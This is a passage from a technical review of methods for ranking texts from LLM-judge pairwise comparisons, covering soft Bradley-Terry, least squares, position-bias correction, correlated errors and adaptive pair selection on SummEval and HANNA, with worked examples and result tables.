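| Consistency | 31.9 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Fluency | 26.3 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Relevance | 42.4 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| Overall | 36.1 | 45.0 | 45.3 |

Soft Bradley-Terry also beat averaging for six of the other seven judges. The two methods would have produced the same rankings if they had used the same probabilities, though Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's "global ranking structure", which they contrast with treating each comparison independently.

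The paper gives the condition that the proof relies on, but writes it as a single sum over all the comparisons. This makes it easy to miss that the condition holds for each text separately, which is why the ranking depends on the totals.

The likely explanation is that the two methods didn't use the same probabilities. Qian and colleagues say they applied the two-order average to all their Bradley-Terry methods. Their formula for the average probability, however, uses the raw values:

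w_i = (sum over every other text j of p_ij) / (N − 1)

Since p_ij is the probability when text i comes first, this formula scores each text using only the 15 comparisons in which it came first and ignores the 15 in which it came second, even though the judge made all 240 comparisons.

A constant pull towards the first place wouldn't do much harm here, because it would help every text. The trouble comes when the effect of order varies from text to text. Suppose the judge compares three summaries and gives these probabilities:

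| Comparison | First text's probability when shown first | Same text's probability when shown second | Two-order average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The raw formula gives A a score of (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. B scores 0.70, the average of 0.80 against C and 0.60 against A when B comes first, so A ranks higher. The two-order averages give A 0.55 and B 0.625, so B ranks higher. Soft Bradley-Terry fitted to those averages would also put B first, and the improvement would look like an effect of the model even though averaging the two orders had already produced it.

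This explanation is an inference from the paper's formulas, and it may not account for the whole gap. The code could differ from the formula, or the fitting program could have stopped too early. The gap also varies a lot. On TopicalChat, the same Llama model scored 51.3 with averaging and 51.2 with soft Bradley-Terry. On SummEval, Llama-3.2-3B did better with averaging, scoring 17.8 compared with 15.7 for soft Bradley-Terry. This variation would make sense if the order of the texts affected some judges and datasets more than others, but it doesn't prove that order is the cause.

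Ranking the summaries by the two-order average would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation should rise from 36.1 to about 45.3 without a Bradley-Terry model. Until someone runs this test, the result is better evidence for using both orders than for fitting a model.

### When some comparisons are missing

The proof fails when the judge has compared only some of the pairs. Each text then has its own set of opponents, so the function F is no longer the same for every text, and a text can get a high average just because its opponents were weak.

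Suppose a judge compares three pairs among four texts, and its probabilities, averaged over both presentation orders, are 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C, and 0.8 for C over D. B's average probability is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55, and C's is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. Averaging ties B and C, even though the judge preferred B when it compared them directly.

C has caught up because one of its opponents was D, the weakest of the four, while B had to face A. Bradley-Terry takes account of this. With only three comparisons in a chain, it can match all three probabilities exactly, so each difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds:

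- s_A − s_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41
- s_B − s_C = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85
- s_C − s_D = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

| Text | Average probability | Soft Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.56 |

The scores also predict results for pairs the judge never compared. A's odds of beating D are 1.5 × 2.33 × 4, or 14 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93.

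Averaging can also produce a wrong order, which is worse than a tie. If C had scored 0.9 against D instead of 0.8, its average would have risen to 0.60, equal to A's and above B's. The Bradley-Terry ranking would still be A, B, C, D, because a bigger win over D mostly shows that D is worse.

Win ratios have the same weakness, since B and C each win one of their two comparisons. Hard Bradley-Terry can separate them but needs a prior, because A is unbeaten. Adding Newman's two imaginary comparisons for each text gives scores of 0.74, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.74.

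With so few verdicts, the model depends heavily on each one. No other comparison in the chain checks the one between B and C. If the judge had wrongly given B 0.3 instead of 0.7, soft Bradley-Terry would have matched that figure exactly too, and ranked C first, followed by A, B and D. Averaging would have led to the same mistake. Comparing A with C would help to catch such an error, because the model would then have two sources of evidence about where C belongs.

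## Treating each comparison as evidence about a score difference

Soft Bradley-Terry counts a probability of 0.70 as seven tenths of a win, although no comparison actually has that outcome. Liusie and colleagues (2024) interpret the same formula more naturally. They treat the judge's probability as evidence about the difference between two texts' scores, then combine the evidence from all the comparisons into one probability distribution over the scores.

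### Multiplying the evidence

Each comparison gives a distribution over the difference s_i − s_j, with high probability for differences that fit the judge's answer and low probability for the rest. The distribution over all N scores is the product

P(s_1, ..., s_N) = (1/Z) × product over comparisons of P(s_i − s_j | p_ij)

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. This is a product of experts, a method from Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999). An "expert" here means one comparison, not a judge. Hinton contrasts the method with averaging distributions, which always makes the result vaguer. A product can be much sharper than any of its factors, because a set of scores must be reasonably probable under every comparison.

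Soft Bradley-Terry is the case where each comparison gives this distribution over d = s_i − s_j:

P(d | p) = (sin(πp)/π) × logistic(d)^p × (1 − logistic(d))^(1 − p)

The factor at the front doesn't depend on the scores, so the most probable scores are the soft Bradley-Terry scores. A single comparison is very weak evidence, though, because its distribution is wide. At p = 0.70 the distribution peaks at a score difference of 0.85, the logarithm of the odds, and its standard deviation is 3.9. At p = 0.50 the standard deviation is 3.1. The scores become well determined only when the distributions from many comparisons are multiplied together.

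### Least squares with Gaussian evidence

If the distribution for a single comparison is instead Gaussian (a normal curve), the best scores have an exact formula and need no step-by-step fitting. But the evaluator has to know the mean and variance for each probability, and finding them would normally require human marks. Liusie and colleagues instead assume, for simplicity, that the variance is the same for every comparison and that the mean is a straight-line function of the probability, c × (p_ij − m). Here m is the probability the judge gives when two texts are equally good, which is 0.5 for a judge without position bias.

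The logarithm of the product is then a constant minus

sum over comparisons of (s_i − s_j − c × (p_ij − m))² / (2 × variance)

so the most probable scores are the ones with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is ordinary least squares, and the variance has no effect on the answer.

To write the solution, let W be the comparison matrix, with one row per comparison and one column per text. Each row has 1 for the text shown first, −1 for the text shown second and 0 elsewhere. Let t be the column of targets p_ij − m. The best scores are

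s = c × (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀt

The inverse doesn't exist yet, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. Liusie and colleagues solve this by adding an anchor, an extra row that sets s_1 to about 0. The anchor determines only the zero point. The spacing depends on c, which scales all the scores equally and can be set to 1.

The six probabilities from the earlier example with three summaries give these rows, with m = 0.5:

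| Row | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 before 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 before 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 before 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 3 before 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 before 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 3 before 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Multiplying out WᵀW and Wᵀt gives three equations:

- 5s_1 − 2s_2 − 2s_3 = 1.00
- −2s_1 + 4s_2 − 2s_3 = −0.20
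- −2s_1 − 2s_2 + 4s_3 = −0.80

Each summary took part in four comparisons, which gives the coefficients of 4, and each pair was compared twice, which gives the −2s. Summary 1 has a coefficient of 5 because it also has the anchor. Adding the three equations gives s_1 = 0, and substituting this into the equations for summaries 2 and 3 gives s_2 = −0.20 and s_3 = −0.30.

The average probabilities were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30, so the gaps between them were 0.30 and 0.15. The gaps between the new scores are 0.20 and 0.10, two thirds as large. With a complete set of comparisons, the new scores are always the average probabilities multiplied by (N − 1)/N and shifted by a constant. The Gaussian method and the average probability therefore had the same Spearman and Pearson correlations for all five judges on SummEval in the 2024 experiments.

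When only some pairs are compared, the formula accounts for each text's opponents, as Bradley-Terry does, but a chain of comparisons must still connect all the texts. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that if the texts split into two groups with no comparisons between them, the score difference between a text in one group and a text in the other can't be estimated. The anchor doesn't help, because it fixes scores only in the group that contains text 1.

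Liusie and colleagues checked both assumptions against human marks. The average difference in marks rose roughly linearly with the judge's probability, and the variance stayed fairly constant, though individual comparisons were very noisy. Because its target is linear in the probability, the Gaussian version gives extreme probabilities less weight than Bradley-Terry does, which could be an advantage if the judge's confidence is exaggerated. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 moves the target by 0.09, as much as going from 0.50 to 0.59. In log odds, the first step is 2.40 and the second is 0.36.

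### Other shapes give nearly the same ranking

Fathullah and Gales put both versions into one general formula:

P(d | p) = f′(d) × q(f(d))

Here f is any function that always increases with d, f′ is its slope, and q is a distribution that depends on the judge's probability. If f(d) = d and q is Gaussian, the result is the least-squares model.

Soft Bradley-Terry comes from letting f be the logistic function and q a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p has a mean of p, and its density at y = logistic(d) is proportional to y^(p − 1) × (1 − y)^(−p). Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic function, y × (1 − y), gives the soft Bradley-Terry formula, y^p × (1 − y)^(1 − p).

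Fathullah and Gales tried five combinations with the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on SummEval, using every comparison. "Normal curve" here means the S-shaped cumulative curve from Thurstone's law.

| Function f | Distribution q | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Gaussian | 42.3 |
| Logistic | Gaussian | 42.3 |
| Normal curve | Gaussian | 42.3 |
| Logistic | Beta | 42.3 |
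| Normal curve | Beta | 42.4 |

Two of the five methods must produce the same order as the average probabilities when the set of comparisons is complete. The straight-line Gaussian scores are those averages on another scale, and soft Bradley-Terry always ranks a complete set in the same order. The other three could produce a different order, but it can't differ much when every text has been compared with the same texts equally often.

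In the model that combines the normal curve with a Gaussian, Fathullah and Gales set both variances to 1, which pulls every score difference strongly towards zero. The fitted scores then span at most about a third of a unit. The normal curve is almost straight over that distance, so the model is nearly the same as least squares.

They also varied the Beta distribution by adding constants g and h to its two parameters. This gives the first text g extra wins and the second h extra wins in every comparison, much like the priors that keep hard Bradley-Terry scores finite. These changes had a negligible effect on the coherence rankings. The shape seems to matter more for how well the width of the distribution identifies unreliable rankings.

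### Adding absolute marks

A product can include other kinds of evidence about the same scores. Fathullah and Gales asked the judge to mark each summary on its own from 1 to 10, and applied softmax to the logits of the ten possible marks. They then replaced these ten probabilities with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

mean = sum of c × p_c

variance = sum of (c − mean)² × p_c

where c now stands for a mark and p_c for its probability. If the judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the mean is 7.1 and the variance is 0.49. The Gaussian for each text goes into the product alongside the comparisons. A judge that is sure of its mark has a small variance, so that mark counts for more.

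Suppose two texts both have this mean and variance, and a single comparison favours the first with a probability of 0.70. The estimated score difference would be 0.85 from the comparison alone and zero from the marks alone. Combining them gives 0.16, which is much closer to the estimate from the marks. On SummEval, the comparisons have more weight because each summary has 30 of them and only one mark.

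Adding the marks raised Flan-T5's average correlation from 42.3 to 43.2. Coherence gained the most (from 49.2 to 50.7) and fluency the least (from 32.5 to 32.9). The marks add only 16 calls per article to the existing 240, or about 7 per cent. However, the result comes from one judge on one dataset, and replacing Flan-T5 with a Qwen2.5 of the same size gained 3.8 points without any marks.

The method may also not get the full benefit. It treats a difference of one mark as a difference of one in latent score, or odds of 2.72 to 1, but there is no reason to expect a judge's 1-to-10 scale to match the Bradley-Terry scale. Rescaling the marks might help, although finding the right scale would probably require some human marks.

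### A parameter for position bias

In the least-squares example, each of the six targets is 0.10 or 0.15 higher than its fitted difference. The judge gave whichever summary was shown first a higher probability than the scores can explain.

Liusie and colleagues account for this bias by changing m, the probability that corresponds to two equal texts. If the texts appear in random positions, the average score difference between the first and the second is zero, so m should be the judge's average probability, which is 0.617 in the example.

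Changing m matters only when the judge sees some pairs in a single order, since a complete set already cancels a constant bias. Suppose the judge makes only the three calls in which the higher-numbered summary comes first, with probabilities of 0.40 (2 before 1), 0.30 (3 before 1) and 0.55 (3 before 2):

| Value of m | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
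| 0.617 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| 0.5, all six calls | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

With m = 0.5, summaries 2 and 3 tie. The corrected value separates them and gives scores close to those from all six calls. But the estimate of m has to come from a larger sample, because the better summary came second in all three of these comparisons, which lowered their average probability to 0.417.

In a Bradley-Terry model, the correction is a constant b inside the logistic function:

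p_ij = logistic(s_i − s_j + b)

Statisticians call b the home advantage, and here the text shown first is the home side. A positive value favours the home side both here and in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025). Liusie and colleagues instead subtract their parameter, so it is negative for a judge that favours the first text.

They set b to the log odds of the average probability, which gives 0.48 in the example. (One line of their appendix has 1 plus the average in the denominator of the odds, where it should have 1 minus the average.) Fathullah and Gales instead choose b and the scores together to maximise the likelihood, which gives 0.60. The first figure is lower because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the same b moves a probability near 0 or 1 less than one near 0.5. The average therefore understates b when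 the texts differ a lot in quality.

Liusie and colleagues tested the parameter b on two judges with 7 billion parameters, using comparisons in only one order. Llama2-chat gave the text shown first an average probability of 0.78, which makes b about 1.27. Mistral's average was 0.51, so its b is only 0.04. Without b, Llama2-chat's rankings improved slowly as comparisons were added. Including it improved them greatly but made little difference to Mistral's. The paper shows these gains only as curves, without figures. Once its bias was corrected, Llama2-chat produced better rankings than Mistral, so a strong bias doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement.

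*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22 per cent of pairs, and on all the others it chose whichever text came first. The Bradley-Terry ranking built from its verdicts in both orders still had a correlation of 67.6 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict in both orders on 78 per cent of pairs, reached only 69.1.

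In the 2024 experiments, judging each pair in one order with the parameter did about as well as judging it in both orders, for the same number of calls. Using one order was often better when there were few comparisons, probably because it covers twice as many different pairs, while using both was sometimes slightly better when there were more.

Liusie and colleagues note that Zermelo's method no longer works once the model includes b, which makes fitting much slower. This slowdown seems avoidable, because Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give a similar method that updates the strengths and the home advantage in turn. Its formulas use only totals of wins, so they should work with fractional wins too.

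The parameter has the same limits as moving the threshold. It corrects only a constant bias, and the evaluator has to estimate it again for each new judge, quality or prompt.

### Comparisons that share their errors

Multiplying the distributions is correct only if each comparison is independent evidence. If an evaluator gives the same judge the same prompt twice, the logits are the same both times, so the second call adds no information, but including it still makes the product narrower. With Gaussian evidence, four copies of one comparison give half the standard deviation of a single copy.

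Real comparisons aren't exact copies, but they share texts and a judge. If a judge likes long summaries, it will overrate a long summary against all 15 opponents. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models that allow for this. One of them gives each item a random error of its own, which enters every comparison that involves the item. For a language model judge, the difference behind a verdict would be

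(s_i + u_i) − (s_j + u_j) + noise

where u_i is the judge's error about text i. More opponents average out the noise but not u_i.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the text errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. For 16 summaries compared in both orders, the least-squares model estimates the standard deviation of the difference between two scores as √(1/16), or 0.25. The true standard deviation is √(1/16 + 2 × 0.3²), or 0.49, nearly twice as large. As comparisons are added, the model's estimate shrinks towards zero, but the true standard deviation can't fall below 0.42.

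A judge that consistently overrates a summary produces the same probabilities as an accurate judge would for a summary that really is better. The scoring model fits both cases equally well, so the comparisons alone can't reveal the error. Detecting it requires human ratings or a judge with different biases.

Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs tend to average out, while mistakes on far-apart pairs tend to push a text's score in one direction. They tested six judges, four of them open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the school texts and on 200 student essays. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, a judge's consistency between the two orders had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking for far-apart pairs, but only 0.25 for close pairs. Twelve points is a small sample, and inconsistency isn't the same as a shared error, but the result fits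 the idea that errors harm a ranking most when they don't cancel.

Overcounting the evidence doesn't necessarily change the ranking. In the least-squares model, adding text errors of equal variance leaves the best scores unchanged and only widens the distribution around them. Giving every comparison the same smaller weight has the same effect in soft Bradley-Terry. Hinton describes an older method, the logarithmic opinion pool, in which the weights add up to 1, so combining identical pieces of evidence leaves the distribution unchanged. For comparisons that overlap only partly, the right weight is between the pool's weight and full weight.

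The weight does affect the ranking when the product also contains absolute marks. Thirty comparisons that share an error about one summary count as 30 separate pieces of evidence, while its absolute mark counts as only one, so the comparisons probably have too much influence on the combined score. The extra certainty also matters when an evaluator uses the distribution to choose the next comparison or to decide whether to trust a ranking.

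## Ranking with only some of the comparisons

An evaluator can usually skip most of the comparisons and lose little accuracy, as long as the scoring method accounts for each text's opponents. Choosing the pairs carefully also helps, though less than the published reductions in comparisons suggest.

### Random subsets

Liusie and colleagues ranked SummEval's summaries from random subsets of 48 of the 240 comparisons for each article. They kept the two orders of each pair together, so 48 calls cover 24 pairs, and each summary meets three of the other 15 on average. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the four qualities:

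| Judge | Win ratio | Hard Bradley-Terry | Average probability | Soft Bradley-Terry | Soft Bradley-Terry, all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 21.6 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 30.8 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 29.7 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 34.1 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 31.2 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 40.5 |

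The choice of method matters a lot here, though it hardly mattered on the complete set. With the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, using probabilities instead of verdicts raises the correlation from 34.1 to 38.4, and soft Bradley-Terry, which also takes opponents into account, raises it to 42.6. Least squares does about as well, at 42.4. A summary with six comparisons has only seven possible win ratios, so many of the 16 summaries tie. Average probabilities rarely tie, but they still reward a summary for meeting weak opponents, as in the earlier chain of four texts.

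Mistral is the exception, losing 4.5 points even with soft Bradley-Terry. Its probabilities may add little information beyond its verdicts, since the hard methods also did slightly better than the soft ones on its complete set of comparisons.

The random choice of comparisons barely affects these averages. For the smaller Flan-T5 with soft Bradley-Terry, the standard deviation between draws was 0.4 points. But each figure averages 100 articles, so an unlucky draw could easily lower the result for a single article by several points.

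### How many comparisons each text needs

The savings are much larger when there are more texts. On HANNA, Liusie and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per story from 5 to 50:

| Judge and quality | Average probability, 5 | Soft Bradley-Terry, 5 | Average probability, 50 | Soft Bradley-Terry, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat 13B, coherence | 39.9 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Llama2-chat 13B, complexity | 51.7 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
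| Llama2-chat 13B, surprise | 34.6 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| Mistral 7B, coherence | 36.6 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B, complexity | 47.3 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B, surprise | 24.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.1 |

In every row, soft Bradley-Terry with five comparisons per story scores within 1.1 points of its result with fifty. Five per story means about 5,280 calls, less than half a per cent of the complete set. The paper doesn't make clear whether a pair judged in both orders counts as one comparison or two; if it counts as one, the number of calls doubles. The exact result for the complete set is unknown because Liusie and colleagues stopped at 200,000 comparisons, about 18 per cent of it. But the two methods have nearly converged by 50 comparisons per story, so more comparisons would probably add little.

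So the number of comparisons per text is a better guide than the share of all pairs. Comparing each summary with three others covers 20 per cent of the pairs on SummEval, while comparing each story with five others covers half a per cent on HANNA.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found something similar when larger open models, of about 27 to 120 billion parameters, judged which of two medical exam questions was harder. They gave each question at least 40 opponents and kept the numbers even by repeatedly pairing the question with the fewest comparisons so far. They then refitted a Bradley-Terry model to random subsets of the data. Most judges reached about 95 per cent of their final correlation with 10 to 15 opponents per question. The paper cites research on human judges that also puts the useful number at around 10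 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, although that research measures how stable the scale is, not how well it matches an outside standard.

More comparisons did little to help a weak judge. On one of the two exams, Gemma-3-27B's correlation with the true difficulties rose only from 5.6 at 5 opponents per question to 6.2 at 40. Gemma-4-31B had a correlation of 40.2 at 5 opponents, so spending a budget on finding a better judge would have helped much more than spending it on extra calls.

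### Choosing the pairs in advance

Random subsets waste some calls. One summary may get six opponents and another only one, and two groups of summaries may have few comparisons linking them. The least-squares model's uncertainty depends on which pairs the evaluator picks but not on the judge's answers, so the evaluator can use the model to choose pairs that avoid these problems before the judge makes any comparisons.

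Under that model, the probability density at the best scores is proportional to √det(WᵀW), where W is the comparison matrix with its anchor row. A larger determinant means a narrower distribution, so the evaluator looks for the set of comparisons with the largest determinant. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so Liusie and colleagues add one comparison at a time. Let A be the inverse of WᵀW. Adding a comparison between texts i and j multiplies the determinant by

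1 + A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij

The best pair to compare next has the largest A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij, which is the variance of the difference between the two scores, divided by the variance of a single comparison.

Suppose four texts start in a chain, with A compared with B, B with C, and C with D. The variance of the difference between two texts is 1 for neighbours, 2 for A and C, and 3 for A and D, because each link adds its own error. A and D have the largest variance, so under the rule they are compared next. This multiplies the determinant by 4, closes the chain into a ring, and reduces the variance for A and D from 3 to 0.75. The largest variance is now 1, for the opposite pairs A and C, and B and D, so one of these pairs is compared next.

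With 48 comparisons on SummEval, this design improved soft Bradley-Terry by 0.5 to 0.8 points over random choice, depending on the judge. It improved the win ratio more, by 1.4 to 1.9 points, probably because the design gives every summary a similar number of comparisons. The advantage disappeared as the number of comparisons grew. The gain is small, but the design requires no extra calls, and an evaluator can reuse it for every article with 16 summaries.

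### Choosing the next pair from the results so far

Adaptive selection uses the current scores to choose the next pair, which a fixed design can't do. It can therefore skip comparisons that would add little, such as comparing two summaries again through other texts when a few comparisons have already made it obvious that one is much better.

Fathullah and Gales start with a standard normal prior on every score. They fit the model to the comparisons so far, use a selection rule to pick the next pair, have the judge compare it, and then refit. The selection rules use the uncertainty in the scores, which is estimated with Laplace's approximation. This replaces the distribution over the scores with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there.

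For texts i and j, let m be the difference between their current best scores. Let v = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij be the variance of that difference, where Σ is the Gaussian's covariance matrix. The rules differ in how they combine m and v.

The minimum-uncertainty rule, from the 2024 paper, picks the pair that would narrow the whole distribution most. It is the determinant rule applied to soft Bradley-Terry, where a comparison is more informative if the texts are close. The evaluator picks the pair with the largest value of

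logistic(m) × logistic(−m) × v

The product of the two logistic terms is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when they differ by 3.

The variance rule drops those terms and picks the largest v.

The probability of reordering is the chance that the current order of two texts is wrong. Suppose text i is ahead, so m is positive. Under the Gaussian, the true difference s_i − s_j has mean m and variance v. The order is wrong if this difference is below zero, which is m/√v standard deviations below the mean. So

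P(s_i < s_j) = Φ(−m/√v)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Since Φ always increases, the pair with the highest probability of reordering is the one with the smallest m/√v. Squaring and inverting gives the same choice in a simpler form, the largest v/m². If text j is ahead, m is negative, but its square is the same, so the rule doesn't change.

Here are three candidate pairs with made-up scores and variances:

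| Pair | m | v | Minimum-uncertainty value | v/m² | Probability of reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.062 | 6.25 | 0.34 |
| C and D | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.159 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| E and F | 3.0 | 1.44 | 0.065 | 0.16 | 0.006 |

The variance rule picks E and F, although there is less than a one per cent chance that their order is wrong. The minimum uncertainty rule picks C and D. The probability of reordering rule picks A and B, whose scores are already the best known of the three pairs but so close that their order could easily change. Comparing A and B seems the best use of a call if the aim is a correct ranking.

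The exact formula isn't critical. Fathullah and Gales replaced m² with other powers of the distance between the scores. A power of zero, which gives the variance rule, did worse on coherence. Most of the others performed similarly, and 0.5 was slightly better than 2.

### What selection saves, and how to count it

To compare the rules, Fathullah and Gales counted how many comparisons each needed to reach 90 per cent of the correlation from all 240. These are the averages for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on SummEval:

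| Rule | Probabilities | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum uncertainty | One order | 82.8 | 39.4 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| Minimum uncertainty | Two-order average | 59.6 | 27.1 | 23.9 | 46.8 |
| Probability of reordering | One order | 28.1 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| Probability of reordering | Two-order average | 20.4 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 18.6 |

For coherence with two-order averages, the probability-of-reordering rule needs about 20 comparisons and the minimum-uncertainty rule about 60. Results are similar for the larger Qwen2.5 judges. With two-order averages, the 14-billion-parameter model needs 20 to 23 comparisons under the reordering rule, depending on the quality being judged, and 49 to 67 under the minimum-uncertainty rule. The variance rule is less dependable. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and probabilities from one order, it needs 63.4 comparisons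 for relevance, while the reordering rule needs 29.4.

The two-order rows probably don't save calls to the judge, even though their figures are lower. Each two-order average takes two calls, and Fathullah and Gales don't say whether they counted calls or pairs. They probably counted pairs. If they had counted calls, the figure of 14.2 for consistency would mean about seven pairs, which can include at most 14 of the 16 summaries. At least two summaries would then have no comparisons, and such a ranking seems unlikely to reach 90 per cent of full performance.

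If the counts are pairs, the 20.4 comparisons for coherence take about 41 calls when both orders are averaged, while the one-order version takes 28. An evaluator who can make only a few calls would then do better to compare more pairs in one order than to average both orders, which agrees with the 2024 experiments.

The 90 per cent target is also fairly lenient. Full performance on coherence is 49.2, so a ranking passes at 44.3. In the 2024 experiments, random choice gave the same judge 96 per cent of its full correlation with 48 calls, averaged over the four qualities. Minimum uncertainty with one order took 53 calls on average to reach 90 per cent, so it may be a poor baseline. However, the two papers' set-ups differ, and Liusie and colleagues found that a version of minimum uncertainty beat random choice when there were few comparisons. The often-quoted saving of about half is measured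 against minimum uncertainty. Fathullah and Gales didn't include random choice in their SummEval comparison, so the saving over random pairs on that dataset is unknown and could be a lot smaller.

In many of these tests, the correlation rose above its full-set value, then fell back as the last comparisons were added. Fathullah and Gales attribute this to overconfidence in the judge's probabilities.

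### Why batches hurt minimum uncertainty

Refitting after every comparison is practical for 16 summaries but very slow for the 1,056 stories in HANNA, so Fathullah and Gales chose HANNA comparisons in batches of 100 or 400. They used Qwen2.5 judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters and stopped at 1 per cent of the complete set. That is about 11,000 comparisons, with each story appearing in about 21 on average.

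This test did include random choice, and minimum uncertainty did much worse than random with both judges. Smaller batches helped minimum uncertainty, but it still did worse than the probability of reordering, which handled large batches far better.

Fathullah and Gales blame a lack of variety within the batch. The rule ranks all the candidate pairs using one set of scores and variances, then takes the top 100 without updating those estimates in between. If the score of one story is very uncertain, v is large for every pair that includes it, so a large part of the batch can go to that story. Suppose the whole batch goes to a story whose variance is 1 and whose opponents have known scores close to its own. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the inverse of the variance. The first four comparisons halve the variance to 0.5, and the other 96 only bring it down to 0.04, while other uncertain stories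 get no comparisons. When the evaluator refits after each comparison, the story's variance falls straight away and the rule soon selects pairs without it.

The reordering rule is probably more robust because it depends more heavily on closeness. As the score difference grows from 0.1 to 1, the logistic part of the minimum-uncertainty formula falls by only about a fifth, while the reordering rule's 1/m² falls by a factor of 100. An uncertain story has few near neighbours, so its pairs can't fill the batch, and the chosen pairs spread along the whole ranking. Limiting how often each story may appear in a batch might help minimum uncertainty too. Xiong and colleagues used a similar balancing method for their exam questions.

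### Sorting instead of fitting

Another way to use fewer comparisons is to sort the texts directly, without a scoring model. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with PAIRS, a method based on merge sort.

Merge sort splits the texts into small groups, sorts each group, and merges them into larger sorted lists. To merge two lists, the judge compares the top remaining text of each, and the winner goes next in the combined ranking. Suppose one list is A, C, the other is B, D, and the judge prefers the texts in alphabetical order. A beats B and goes first, B beats C and goes second, and C beats D, so C goes third and D last. The merge takes three comparisons, and the judge never has to compare A with D. Sorting 16 summaries this way takes at most 49 comparisons, and sorting 1,056 stories takes at most about 9,600, out of 557,040 possible pairs.

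Merging can skip comparisons because it assumes that the judge is consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats D, A would also beat D. When that assumption fails, a single wrong verdict can cause lasting errors in the ranking. If the judge wrongly prefers the top text of one list, the merge places that text ahead of everything left in both lists and never returns to it.

PAIRS-beam, the more thorough version, keeps several possible rankings at once. When the judge's preference between two texts is uncertain, the method tries both orders. Liu and colleagues count a preference as uncertain if its entropy is above 0.6, which with natural logarithms means a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71. The method scores each partial ranking by multiplying the probabilities that each text beats the one directly below it, then keeps the highest-scoring rankings. Keeping more rankings takes more comparisons,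 and in the worst case the total approaches the number of all pairs.

For HANNA, the method first sorts 100 stories and then places each of the others by binary search. The judge compares a new story with the middle one of the 100, then with the middle one of the half it was placed in, and so on. Placing each story takes about seven comparisons, but an early mistake can put it in the wrong half permanently.

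The starting order of the texts affects the result. Over ten runs on SummEval coherence, the 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat averaged 14.9 with plain merging and 16.0 with the beam, and the standard deviation fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Mistral averaged 25.6 with plain merging and 27.6 with the beam.

Liusie and colleagues compared PAIRS-beam with soft Bradley-Terry fitted to random comparisons. Soft Bradley-Terry used three comparisons per text on SummEval (48 in all) and five per story on HANNA, and it did better in 12 of the 14 combinations of judge and quality. With Llama2-chat as the judge, it scored 29 against 17 for PAIRS-beam on SummEval coherence and 48 against 17 on HANNA complexity. With the same judge, PAIRS-beam scored higher on SummEval consistency, 31 against 24.

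The test isn't quite fair, though. The PAIRS figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, which came from their own prompts and an older version of Mistral. The Llama2-chat results at least use the same model, and some of those gaps are too large for the prompt to explain easily. A fitted model also has an advantage when the judge is unreliable, because every comparison can still change every score. Sorting makes more sense when the judge is consistent or when a service returns only verdicts.

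### Scores for whole sets of essays

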